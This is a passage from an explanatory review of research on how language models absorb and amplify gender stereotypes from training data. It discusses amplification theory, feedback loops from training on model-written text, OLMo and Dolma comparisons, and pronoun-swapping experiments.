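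The researchers tested this on artificial data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong clue, and 1,000 weak clues all pointed to the same class. The classifier chose that class about 74% of the time instead of 50%. The best-guess effect can't explain this result because the classes were evenly split. In similar tests, the bias shrank as the number of training examples rose from 100 to 1,000.

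The researchers also removed weak clues from an image classifier that predicted whether a photograph of a celebrity was labelled "attractive". Its bias towards one answer fell from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2, and its accuracy rose slightly. This is good evidence that the weak clues caused the bias, at least in that classifier.

Gendered wording consists of weak clues. The word "competitive" barely predicts gender by itself, but a job advertisement can contain several agentic words like it, and a model that gave each one slightly too much weight could greatly overestimate the chance that the job belongs to a man. Language models have plenty of text about engineers and nurses, so a shortage of data is more likely to be a problem for rare jobs and for the much smaller datasets used in fine-tuning. Leino and colleagues studied classifiers, so applying their explanation to language models is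 only a hypothesis.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, approached the problem mathematically. They analyzed ridge regression, a simple method that predicts a number by adding up weighted clues while keeping the weights small, and extended it to imitate models of different sizes. They define amplification differently from Wang and Russakovsky, following earlier work by Bell and Sagun:

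amplification = gap in error between two groups with one shared model ÷ gap in error with a separate model for each group

A result above 1 means sharing a model makes the gap larger. The main prediction is that this tends to happen when the model has more adjustable numbers than training examples, even if both groups are equally large. Longer training then widens the gap further, up to a limit. Smaller models tend to narrow it. The researchers conclude that there may be a best time to stop training.

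They also tested the theory on a neural network that classified red and green handwritten digits. They mislabeled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones, and the theory correctly predicted that a shared model would reduce the gap in error.

The theory supports the general point that a model's size and training time can affect bias even if the data stay the same. But it describes a gap in error rather than a link between gender and a job, and the researchers didn't test any language models. Their prediction also can't be checked against the V-shape that Hall and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things.

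### Do larger models have stronger stereotypes?

Researchers have tested the effect of size directly in language models, though the best-known results come from models that are now very old. In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022), Tal, Magar and Schwartz compared different sizes of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, which can fill in missing words.

In one test, Tal and colleagues gave models the sentence "___ worked as a [job]". They measured how much naming the job raised the probability of the stereotypical pronoun, compared with leaving the job blank too. The average effect grew with model size in both families they tested this way, RoBERTa and T5. They cite a 2020 analysis of GPT-2 that also found more gender bias in larger versions.

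The other test used sentences such as "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time", where the model has to work out who "she" is. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and changing the pronoun changed their answers less often, but a larger share of their mistakes followed the stereotype. In DeBERTa, that share rose from 17% in the smallest version to 29% in the middle one and 41% in the largest. It rose from 11% to 21% in RoBERTa and from 9% to 16% in T5.

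The two tests conflict less than they seem to. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so their total number of stereotyped mistakes can still be lower even if a larger share of their mistakes are stereotyped. They are also better at identifying the person when the sentence contains enough information to do so. If the sentence gives only a job title, the model has to rely on the stereotype, which the larger models had learned more strongly.

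The gap test is closer to a neutral prompt, but Tal and colleagues had no measure of the training text to compare the scores with, so they couldn't tell whether a larger model exaggerates the text's pattern or just reproduces it more accurately than a smaller one. The trend also may not hold for current systems, because the largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and none of the models was a chatbot.

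### Training on text that models wrote

AI-generated text is now common on the web, and developers also produce it as training material. If a model slightly exaggerates a pattern, the next model trained on its output starts from the exaggerated version.

Suppose a model learns its training text perfectly but writes at a temperature of 0.7, and each later model does the same with only the previous model's output. If "he" starts with a 60% share and "she" with 40%, the share for "he" rises to 64% after one round, then to 70%, 77%, 84% and 92%. After five rounds, the share for "she" has fallen to 8%.

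Fresh human text limits this exaggeration. If half of each round's training text is human writing with the original split, the share of "he" in the output levels off at about 72%. At a temperature of 1, the share doesn't tend to rise or fall, although rare words and phrases can still disappear by chance. Researchers call the gradual loss of rare material, and the decline in quality that follows, model collapse.

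*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023), which uses the gender bias of a model's predictions as an example, reaches a similar but more general conclusion that the amount of amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Text generated at a low temperature doesn't behave like such samples.

Model-written text contains stereotypes that a later model could learn. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that crowd workers had received for writing short sentences about photo captions. The models' sentences had gender stereotypes similar to those in the crowd workers' sentences. In both sets, words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity. The researchers didn't train new models on the sentences, so they didn't test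 whether a later model would learn these stereotypes.

In image generation, the whole loop can have drastic effects. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained a series of image generators, each on pictures made by the one before. With celebrity photographs, the gender they treated as the minority eventually fell to 0% of the output. With another collection of faces, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups survived, and the researchers found it hard to predict which group would take over. Mixing in original pictures slowed the decline. The researchers tracked how often each gender appeared, and also trained classifiers on the pictures to predict attractiveness and compared their results for the two genders, but they didn't test which jobs went with which gender. Within about five rounds, the pictures also became useless for training these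 classifiers, which is much more damage than a subtle bias.

### Does the bias keep growing?

Research on how languages change suggests that a model might not exaggerate what it was trained on. In iterated learning, each learner studies what the previous one produced, and over time the material comes to reflect the learners' own tendencies. A bias in training text should likewise grow if it is weaker than the model's own bias and shrink if it is stronger.

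*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which this process gradually amplified subtle biases in language models, but it refers to biases in general, not to gender. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues ran experiments of this type in 2024 by giving the model examples in its prompt. The 2026 paper uses fine-tuning instead, and notes that passing more text from one round to the next (50,000 passages in its case) slows the amplification but doesn't stop it.

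Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) tested gender bias directly in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They started with sets of low, medium or high gender bias, each containing 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. They had Gemma 2, a small Google model, write five new instructions from each one. They then repeated this twice with the new instructions, which gave 6,250 per set in the last round.

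One measure was the share of instructions whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, were much closer to male-associated examples than to female-associated ones, or the reverse. This share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the low-bias set, but fell from 18.0% to 13.4% in the medium-bias set and from 27.3% to 20.3% in the high-bias set. The researchers interpret this as movement towards the model's own level of bias, around 11% to 13%.

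The other measure was the share of instructions with gendered words that paired a pronoun with a stereotypical job. It rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the low-bias set and from 46.7% to 57.9% in the medium-bias set, and hardly changed in the high-bias set. In the medium-bias set, then, bias fell by one measure and rose by the other. The high-bias set was still well above the supposed resting level after three rounds. The same model wrote every round without retraining, so these results describe repeated prompting, not a loop in which models learn from each other's text.

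The most direct evidence on retraining comes from *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 jobs. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training. In one version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so about half of the text was still human-written. In the other, it was given three examples and wrote a whole biography. For each round, the researchers either kept training the same model or went back to an earlier copy.

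After every round, they gave the model human biographies and asked it to choose between two related jobs, such as nurse and physician. For each job, they compared the model's accuracy on biographies of men with its accuracy on biographies of women. The table shows the typical gap in percentage points, calculated so that large gaps count for more.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
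|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued openings, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Continued openings, earlier copy | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, earlier copy | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

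Repeated training on human text didn't widen the gap, so the model-written text probably caused the increase. The gap also grew before the model's general abilities declined much. After one round of training on continued openings, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had hardly changed.

The evidence that bias compounds from round to round is weaker. The gap jumped in the first round in all four versions, but in the third version it was barely higher after five rounds than after one. In the second, it returned almost to where it started. By then, though, the model's MMLU score had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give, so the gap may have shrunk only because the model was failing at everything.

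The gender gap grew sharply for some jobs when the same model kept learning from continued openings. Its recognition rate was 9 points higher for female nurses than for male ones at the start, and 43 points higher after five rounds. For attorneys, whom it had to tell apart from paralegals, the advantage for men grew from 21 points to 49. But the gap for surgeons disappeared, and the one for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in the last three rounds, so results for single jobs are very noisy. Two other bias tests also gave conflicting results. The score on one doubled, while on the other the model preferred stereotypical sentences slightly less often than at the start.

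Proskurina and colleagues tested a language model that learned from its own writing and found that the link between gender and jobs generally became stronger. But the model's task was to name a person's job from their biography. The researchers didn't ask it to write about a nurse whose gender wasn't given, so the effect on answers to neutral prompts remains unknown.

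## Do stereotypes in pre-training text reappear in a model's answers?

Researchers can check whether a model repeats its training text only if they can search that text. Most companies keep their training text secret, so outsiders have had to work with public collections such as Wikipedia, which make up only part of what a commercial model learns from. If 90% of the engineers in the answers of such a company's model are men, outsiders can't tell whether men were 70% or 95% of the engineers in its training text.

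The OLMo models avoid this problem because the Allen Institute publishes both the models and their training text. Thaler and colleagues used an early one, OLMo 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from the Dolma dataset. It is weak by current standards, but its training text and two chatbots built on it are open to inspection.

### Counting jobs in the text

The researchers listed 220 occupations, from accountant to zoologist, and replaced gendered titles, such as "spokesman", with neutral ones. For each occupation, they took up to 100,000 Dolma documents that mentioned it, split them into sentences and looked for those that also contained a gendered word. Their male list had 15 words, including "he", "husband" and "uncle".

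Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female, and the most female was homemaker, at 84.8%. The imbalance extends beyond jobs, since fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to earlier research that Thaler and colleagues cite.

The researchers measured how lopsided the occupations were by the distance of women's share from an even split, which can be at most 0.5. The average in Dolma was 0.25, so a typical occupation was 25 percentage points from even, or about three men for every woman. Construction scored 0.37, computing 0.32, and healthcare support 0.01.

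A job can have a low score even if the text stereotypes it. Dolma mentions few women overall, which brings jobs with a female stereotype close to an even split. Sector scores can also hide differences between jobs. Cleaning scored 0.02, but one of its four jobs, homemaker, is 35 points from an even split. Averaging the four distances would give at least 0.09, so the score must come from combining the jobs first, which lets jobs that lean male and jobs that lean female cancel out.

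### Comparing the text with three models

Thaler and colleagues then tested the base model and the two chatbots, one trained with instruction tuning only and the other with both instruction tuning and preference training. For the base model, they wrote 13 neutral sentence openings, such as "The [occupation] enjoys", five positive ones, such as "The diligent [occupation] excels at", and five negative ones, such as "The negligent [occupation] fails at".

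Each model answered every prompt under four decoding settings. Two used temperatures of 1 and 0.7. The third allowed only the 40 most likely tokens, and the fourth allowed only the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. Each model wrote 50 answers for every combination of occupation, prompt and setting. That makes about a million answers per model, although the paper gives a total of more than 16 million.

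| | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share since Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After preference training as well | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The first and last rows have the same distance score, but Dolma has too few women and the final chatbot has too many. Most jobs went from mainly male in the training text to mainly female in the chatbot's answers, so the equal scores don't mean that the chatbot reproduced its training text.

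The plus signs in the last column mean more women. They don't mean stronger stereotypes, because 192 of the 220 occupations didn't lean female in the text.

### The base model moved almost every job towards men

The stereotypes in Dolma, the pre-training text, reappeared in the base model's answers. Occupations with more women in Dolma generally had more women in the answers, and this correlation was strong for every type of prompt and every decoding setting.

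Whether they became stronger is less clear. The distance score can be converted back into women's share, because the average changes show which side of 50% each sector was on:

| Sector | Dolma | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 13% | 7% | 22% | 27% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | 23% | 32% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | about 50% | 70% |
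| Science | 26% | 22% | 72% | 81% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | 30% | 72% | 81% |
| Personal care | 58% | 52% | 74% | 77% |

In 21 of the 22 sectors, women's share was lower in the base model's answers than in Dolma. The exception was cleaning, where it was 2.7 points higher. The lower share makes construction look more stereotyped but makes personal care, which includes hairdressers and nannies, look less so. The gap between those two sectors was 45 points in both Dolma and the base model's answers.

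Most of the base model's "amplification" therefore came from a general shift towards men. The model wrote about fewer women in nearly every kind of work, whatever the stereotype. Because most jobs in Dolma already leaned male, this shift raised the average distance from an even split from 0.25 to 0.35. If the model had exaggerated female stereotypes as well as male ones, it would have made personal care more female, which it did not.

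### The chatbots wrote about more women, but not equally in all jobs

After further training, women's share rose in almost every sector. In the final chatbot, it rose most in science and engineering, by about 51 percentage points each, but by only 10 points in construction and 7 in repair. The manual trades therefore still had the lowest shares of women, and Thaler and colleagues conclude that the old segregation of jobs persisted.

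That conclusion fits the extremes better than the middle. In Dolma, women's share was more than twice as high in personal care as in science, but in the final chatbot's answers it was slightly higher in science. The chatbots' answers still associated builders and mechanics with men, but did not reproduce Dolma's whole ranking. The researchers describe the correlation between the chatbots' answers and Dolma as moderate to low.

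The column for the instruction-tuned model is the least certain. Its distance scores imply that 72% of the scientists were women, but adding the reported average rise to the share in Dolma gives only 58%. For the other two models, the two calculations agree to within a few percentage points.

The prompts also changed between the base model and the chatbots, from unfinished sentences to requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". Several of the requests asked for a candidate to hire, and some of the traits were different. "Diligent" became "reliable" in one pair of prompts, and "unmotivated" became "poorly trained" in another. The rise from the base model to the first chatbot therefore combines the effects of training and these prompt changes. The two chatbots received identical prompts, so the further rise of almost 17 points between them has to come from preference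 training. Thaler and colleagues didn't analyze the data used for either kind of training.

### How much did the prompts and settings matter?

Prompt type and decoding setting together explained 2.2% of the variation in women's share for the base model, 2.7% after instruction tuning and 0.7% after preference training.

These percentages may understate the effects. If the total variance includes the large differences between occupations, a prompt can matter and still explain very little of the variance. For example, if women's share has a standard deviation of 20 points, 2.2% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points, which isn't trivial next to an average change of 8.5. The results are still good evidence that the main pattern doesn't depend on one lucky choice of prompt.

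Temperature had a clearer effect on OLMo 3, a newer model that Gadhia and colleagues tested over a wider range, from 0.2 to 1.0. They found that higher temperatures lowered the odds of a female character, and their estimate implies that the odds at 1.0 were about 40% of those at 0.2. This fits how decoding works, since OLMo 3 usually leaned towards women and a low temperature makes the likelier choice even more likely. Thaler and colleagues went no lower than 0.7, where the effect should be weaker.

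### Is the base model's shift towards men real?

The missing 8.5 points could come from comparing neutral prompts with sentences that state gender, the same mismatch that inflated the results for image captions. Better matching removed about 8 points from the caption results, so a similar effect could explain nearly all of the gap here. But nobody has measured the effect of this mismatch in Dolma, and captions differ from ordinary sentences in many ways.

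A second possible cause is the rule for discarding answers. Texts that mention both a man and a woman are discarded, and a long text is more likely to mention both. The paper describes counting Dolma sentence by sentence but classifying each answer as a whole, and the prompts were meant to produce long answers. If men are mentioned more often than women, the rule removes a larger share of the texts about women than of the texts about men.

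For example, suppose that 30 of 100 answers are about women and 70 are about men. If 40% of the answers about women also mention a man, dropping those leaves 18. If 25% of the answers about men also mention a woman, dropping those leaves 52.5. Women's share falls from 30% to about 26%, even though the model's answers haven't changed. Single sentences mix genders less often, so a smaller share of Dolma would be dropped.

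Both effects would lower women's share in most jobs, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The base model may therefore have reproduced its training text quite accurately. A matched comparison would also need passages from Dolma as long as the answers.

The newer OLMo 3 also shows that not all base models shift towards men. Gadhia and colleagues checked 84 occupations and found that, for nearly all of them, OLMo 3's base version wrote about more women than US labour statistics would suggest. For most jobs, OLMo 7B's base version wrote about fewer women than the statistics would suggest. The researchers then studied 15 of the occupations in detail, including some that are mostly male in reality but mostly female in the OLMo 3 base model's text.

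The two studies used different prompts, and the ones for OLMo 3 also stated the person's education. The training text had changed too. Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words in OLMo 3's instruction-tuning data but not in its pre-training text, so their results don't show whether the base model learned its preference for women from the pre-training text. One possible explanation is that recent web text contains more stories written by chatbots, which tend to make more of their characters women, but the study doesn't test this.

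### What remains when the gendered words are gone?

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, tested models on sentences without obvious clues to gender, such as job titles. If models learn gender bias only from words associated with one gender, "he" and "she" should be about equally likely in these sentences.

The researchers began by scoring words. They used the Pile, a public collection of text on which several of the tested models had trained, and counted how often each word appeared close to "she" and to "he", in windows of ten words. The score is

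score(w) = log[ P(w, she) / (P(w) × P(she)) ] − log[ P(w, he) / (P(w) × P(he)) ]

- P(w, she) is the probability of finding the word w and "she" in the same window.
- P(w) × P(she) is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated.
- Each logarithm therefore measures how much more often the word and the pronoun occur together than chance would predict.

A positive score means the word is associated more with "she", and a negative score means it is associated more with "he". Common words such as "time", "good" and "work" score close to zero. "Dormitory" leans slightly female and "motivational" slightly male.

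Belem and colleagues picked 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write short sentences that each contained one of the words and a pronoun. They then swapped the pronoun in each sentence to make pairs such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". ChatGPT judged whether each sentence sounded natural, and the researchers dropped any pair in which at least one did not. Finally, they removed every pair that contained a word with a score above 0.65 or below −0.65.

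The last filter left only 409 of the 1,586 sentences in WinoBias and 107 of the 240 in Winogender, two older tests of gender bias that use job titles. Six computer scientists checked samples of the new sentences and on average judged 97% of them neutral.

The researchers compared the probability of the two versions of each sentence in 28 models, including OLMo 7B, Llama 2 and Mistral. They called a model neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. The models were neutral on only about 9% to 41% of the pairs. For the pair about appreciating someone's presence, 22 of the 28 models gave the version with "he" a higher probability.

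Filtering out the gendered words made little difference. On the shortest new sentences, which had few gendered words to begin with, the share of neutral pairs changed by at most 1.3 points. The older tests are more informative because the filter removed most of their sentences, but even there the largest improvements were about 6 points on WinoBias and 12 on Winogender.

OLMo 7B's preference for "he" or "she" depended on what the sentence was about. On the filtered WinoBias sentences, it leaned towards "he" more often than "she" by 72 percentage points. On the shortest new sentences, it leaned towards "she" more often, by 48 points. Llama 2's largest version leaned towards "he" more often on both, by 65 and 27 points. OLMo 7B, the base model that wrote about too many men in Thaler and colleagues' test, therefore has no fixed preference for "he".

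### Does that rule out the training text as the cause?

Belem and colleagues conclude that the preferences may not be a simple effect of the training data. Their reasoning is that a model which has learned its text accurately should have no preference in a sentence without gendered words. But the scores don't quite support this step. With natural logarithms, the formula can be rearranged to give the ratio of the two pronouns near a word:

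P(he, w) / P(she, w) = [P(he) / P(she)] × e^(−score)

For a word with a score of zero, the last term is 1, so the ratio is the same as in the whole text. If "he" is twice as common as "she" overall, it is also twice as common near a "neutral" word. A model that reproduced this ratio would make the "he" sentence about twice as likely as the "she" sentence. This is over the limit of 1.65, so the test would count the model as biased.

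The general frequency of "he" could therefore explain part of the preference for "he" without any link to particular words, but not why OLMo 7B and several other models prefer "she" in the new sentences.

The filter can also miss other clues. It checks only the most gendered word in a sentence, so several words that each lean slightly toward the same gender can get through, and their effects can add up. Even the strictest version of the filter passed "Brad is known for" followed by a pronoun and "creativity", though ChatGPT's check for natural sentences caught it. The scores also come from the Pile, while OLMo 7B was trained on Dolma.

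Some of the preferences may be accidents of training. Belem and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, a family of open models, trained on the Pile with and without its duplicate documents. On the shortest sentences, removing duplicates raised the share of neutral pairs by 6.5 points in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and lowered it by 11.7 points in the 12-billion-parameter model. Neither removing duplicates nor increasing model size had a consistent effect across the family. Tal and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in larger models, but their tests were built around jobs, which have gender stereotypes that a model can learn.

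The experiment shows that a list of gendered words can't account for all of a model's gender bias. A model may favor one gender in a sentence where no single word suggests it, and tests that contain only stereotyped sentences will miss this. But the cause could still be in the training text, either in combinations of words or in how often each pronoun appears overall.

### Women who are younger on the page than at work

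A model can write about equal numbers of men and women and still describe them differently. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, looked for such differences in the ages given to men and women. Age makes a good test because it can be checked against official statistics on working men and women. According to the US census, the two groups have not clearly differed in age since 2009.

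In online pictures, however, women looked younger than men. The researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and found this age gap in every source. Some of the evidence came from human judgements, with three people classifying each face, but the gap also appeared among celebrities whose dates of birth are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb, and 3.3 years younger in those from Wikipedia.

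The comparison with the census is coarse because the census doesn't break down age by both gender and occupation, so the researchers had to group 867 occupations and social roles into five broad industries. In sales, natural resources and management, the age gap on Google was larger than in any census year they examined. In production and services, women were older than men in the census, but men were older on Google. The correlation between the two sources was only 0.13. These results show a distortion across whole industries, but not how inaccurate the pictures are for individual occupations such as surgeon or plumber.

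To look for the same pattern in text, Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an old base model trained mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They studied its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, rather than text it generated. For each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, they measured how close the embedding was to those of 50 sentences about males, such as "he is a boy", and 50 matching sentences about females. They used another two sets of sentences to represent youth and old age.

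Roles closer to men were also closer to old age, with a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" were at the young, female end, and "chairman of the board" was at the old, male end. Eight other language models gave similar results.

The correlation is very high, but it doesn't measure age in years, so it can't be compared directly with the census. It may also partly reflect rank, because for some of the older models the researchers represented old age with the words "adult", "senior" and "elder", and "senior" can also mean high-ranking. The results held with longer lists that included "elderly" and "retired", so rank is less likely to be the whole explanation.

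### The résumé experiment

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether the pattern reappears in a chatbot's answers. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, write almost 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most prompts included one of 32 names, 16 women's and 16 men's, that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The model wrote 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation.

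The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years later, and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. The name was the only part of the prompt that could have caused these differences.

These prompts were not neutral, because a name usually reveals a person's gender. The researchers also requested 2,700 résumés with neutral prompts that gave no name or gender. Compared with these résumés, adding a woman's name lowered the applicant's age and adding a man's name raised it. In a third version, the prompt gave no name, and the model had to choose and state the applicant's gender. The men it invented were 1.3 years older than the women, which is close to the gap with given names.

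A difference of a year or two can't be seen in a single résumé. According to Stanford's summary of the research (2025), the researchers criticize companies for relying too much on simple filtering. A filter that looks for offensive or openly sexist language would remove nothing from these résumés, because each is plausible on its own.

In the second half of the experiment, ChatGPT gave each résumé a score from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, so older men did best. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men. The differences were small, with predicted scores for men and women of all ages within a few points of each other when the researchers controlled for name and occupation.

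Whether ChatGPT amplifies the link between women and youth again depends on what its résumés are compared with. Their 1.6-year age gap is larger than the gap in the workforce, which is close to zero, but smaller than the gap in celebrity pictures from IMDb or Wikipedia. The model didn't learn from those pictures, however. The study also has no official figures on men's and women's years of relevant experience, so the 0.92-year gap in experience can't be checked in the same way.

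ChatGPT's training text is secret, and its developer trained it further after the base stage. The researchers found the same link between women and youth in online pictures, in GPT-2's embeddings and in the résumés, which makes web text a likely source. They couldn't trace the link from training text to answers, as Thaler and colleagues did with gender stereotypes about jobs, and they leave it to future research to explain how the bias spreads.

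## What happens to the answers when the training text is changed on purpose?

Thaler and colleagues found that jobs with more women in OLMo's training text also had more women in the base model's answers. This correlation doesn't prove that the pronouns near a job title caused the answers. Texts about engineers differ from texts about nurses in many other ways, and any of those differences could teach a model to write "he" or "she". To test whether the pronouns are the cause, researchers have to change the gendered words, train the model on the edited text and see whether its behavior changes.

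### Swapping pronouns late in training

The best-known experiment of this kind used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The developers saved copies of each model throughout training and recorded the exact order of the text, so they could return to an earlier copy and repeat the rest of its training with altered text. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues did this with four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion training tokens, about 7% of the total, and left everything else unchanged. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

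One test was a version of WinoBias. The model read a sentence about two workers, such as a mover and a librarian, and chose whether "him" or "her" could replace one of the job titles. A model that always chose the stereotypical pronoun would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5. The swap lowered the score in every model, and the largest model went from favoring the stereotypical pronoun to favoring the opposite one.

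Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which checks how often a model finds a stereotypical sentence more likely than a less stereotypical version of it. The drop was clearest in the larger models, which were also more biased to begin with. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined.

This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training text affect gender bias, because nothing else in the text changed. But the swap made pronouns feminine in texts about nurses as well as engineers, so it didn't balance the genders within each job. A model that always answered "her" would score about 0.5 on this test and look unbiased, since about half of the jobs are stereotypically female. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general preference for "her" rather than from changed links between jobs and genders. That preference can't easily explain a score below 0.5, though, so the largest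 model's links probably changed too.

### Swapping pronouns only around certain jobs

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the training text of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 more selectively, altering only documents that mentioned a job for which the model already showed a bias. If the model linked the job to men, they made the masculine pronouns in those documents feminine. In a separate run, they made feminine pronouns masculine for jobs the model linked to women. They then repeated a short stretch of early pre-training with the altered documents.

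| Model | Jobs the model linked to | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Sentence pairs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Men | 12.1% | 0.6% | 82 |
| 7 billion | Men | 7.7% | 0.4% | 29 |
| 1 billion | Women | 7.1% | 0.7% | 91 |
| 7 billion | Women | 4.5% | 0.4% | 18 |

The test again used WinoBias, but this time the sentence contained the pronoun and the model had to say which worker the pronoun referred to. The researchers picked pairs of sentences that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other pronoun. After the swap, the gap in accuracy between the two versions shrank in both models and for both groups of jobs. It shrank more in the smaller model, which was also more biased.

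A general preference for "she" can't produce this result, because the model chooses a job, not a pronoun. So the swap probably weakened the link between these jobs and one gender. The researchers also repeated the training on the original text for comparison and ran each version three times, since even identical runs gave different results. These precautions were necessary because some tests had as few as 18 sentence pairs.

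Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that pronouns near job titles are one cause of the bias but not the only one. Their experiments on facts suggest other possible causes. When they removed every document that mentioned both "France" and "Paris", and did the same for other facts that the model had just learned, its accuracy fell but was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always given the most common answer. The model may have learned these facts partly from earlier text or from indirect connections, and it could have learned to associate jobs with gender in the same way.

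### Fine-tuning on a few rewritten passages

Repeating part of pre-training takes a lot of computation, so most researchers fine-tune a finished model instead. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested how little text fine-tuning needs. They chose the Wikipedia passages where BERT's predictions for hidden words leaned most strongly toward one gender. They replaced the gendered words in these passages, either with neutral ones such as "they" or with phrases such as "he or she". Ten passages contained 191 gendered words on average, and 100 contained 1,028. They fine-tuned BERT on the rewritten passages, going through them 30 times.

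The table shows how often the model preferred the stereotypical option on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, a similar test. A score of 50 means no preference. The last column shows how often it preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one.

| Replacement | Passages | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Meaningful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2 |
| "he or she" | 10 | 59.4 | 54.6 | 80.3 |
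| "he or she" | 100 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 78.7 |
| "they" | 10 | 60.3 | 55.5 | 84.0 |
| "they" | 100 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 83.6 |

Fine-tuning on ten passages lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by two or three points, but using 100 made little further difference. With "they", 100 passages gave worse scores than ten on both tests, and the StereoSet score ended slightly higher than before fine-tuning.

The phrases reduced bias more but also made the model worse at language, probably because "he or she" sounds odd in many sentences. A model that chose at random would score 50 on both bias tests, so some of the apparent reduction in bias may come from the model getting worse overall.

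### When neutral rewriting seems to increase bias

Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, used far more text, about 514,000 tokens from news, web pages and Wikipedia. They started with words such as "spokesman", which appeared about three times as often as "spokeswoman" in a large sample of web text. They compiled 692 pairs of gendered words and neutral alternatives and used them to rewrite the text. In a second version, they also changed "he" and "she" to "they", so "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters".

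The researchers fine-tuned three models, GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and RoBERTa, on each version of the training text for either one or three passes, which gave four results per model. Their second test, RedditBias, compares sentences from Reddit, such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning", with versions that reverse the gender. A negative score means that the model favors the stereotype.

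| Model | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | RedditBias before | RedditBias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9 | 54.2 to 55.0 | −1.28 | −2.01 to −0.77 |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.7 | 50.8 to 51.9 | −1.83 | −2.72 to −2.06 |
| RoBERTa | 60.2 | 49.0 to 56.3 | −0.50 | −2.62 to 0.22 |

All 12 fine-tuned models looked less biased than before on CrowS-Pairs, but ten looked more biased on RedditBias, including all four versions of Phi-1.5. Bartl and Leavy report that fine-tuning can reduce bias on RedditBias in the other two models, but this happened in only one of the four versions of each.

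The experiment also doesn't show how much the rewriting itself mattered, because Bartl and Leavy compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the same text without the rewriting. Any extra training on news and web pages might have raised or lowered the scores.

### Making a model stereotypical on purpose

Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning BERT on two sets of Wikipedia sentences that were identical except for the gendered words. Each sentence contained one word for a man or woman and one stereotyped word, such as "childcare" or "programming". The researchers changed the gendered words where necessary so that every sentence fit the stereotype in one set and contradicted it in the other.

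WEAT tests whether a model's embeddings place male words closer to science and female words closer to art. A score of zero means no link. The stereotypical model scored 0.93 and the anti-stereotypical one −0.75. Only the gendered words differed between the two training texts, so those words must have caused the gap.

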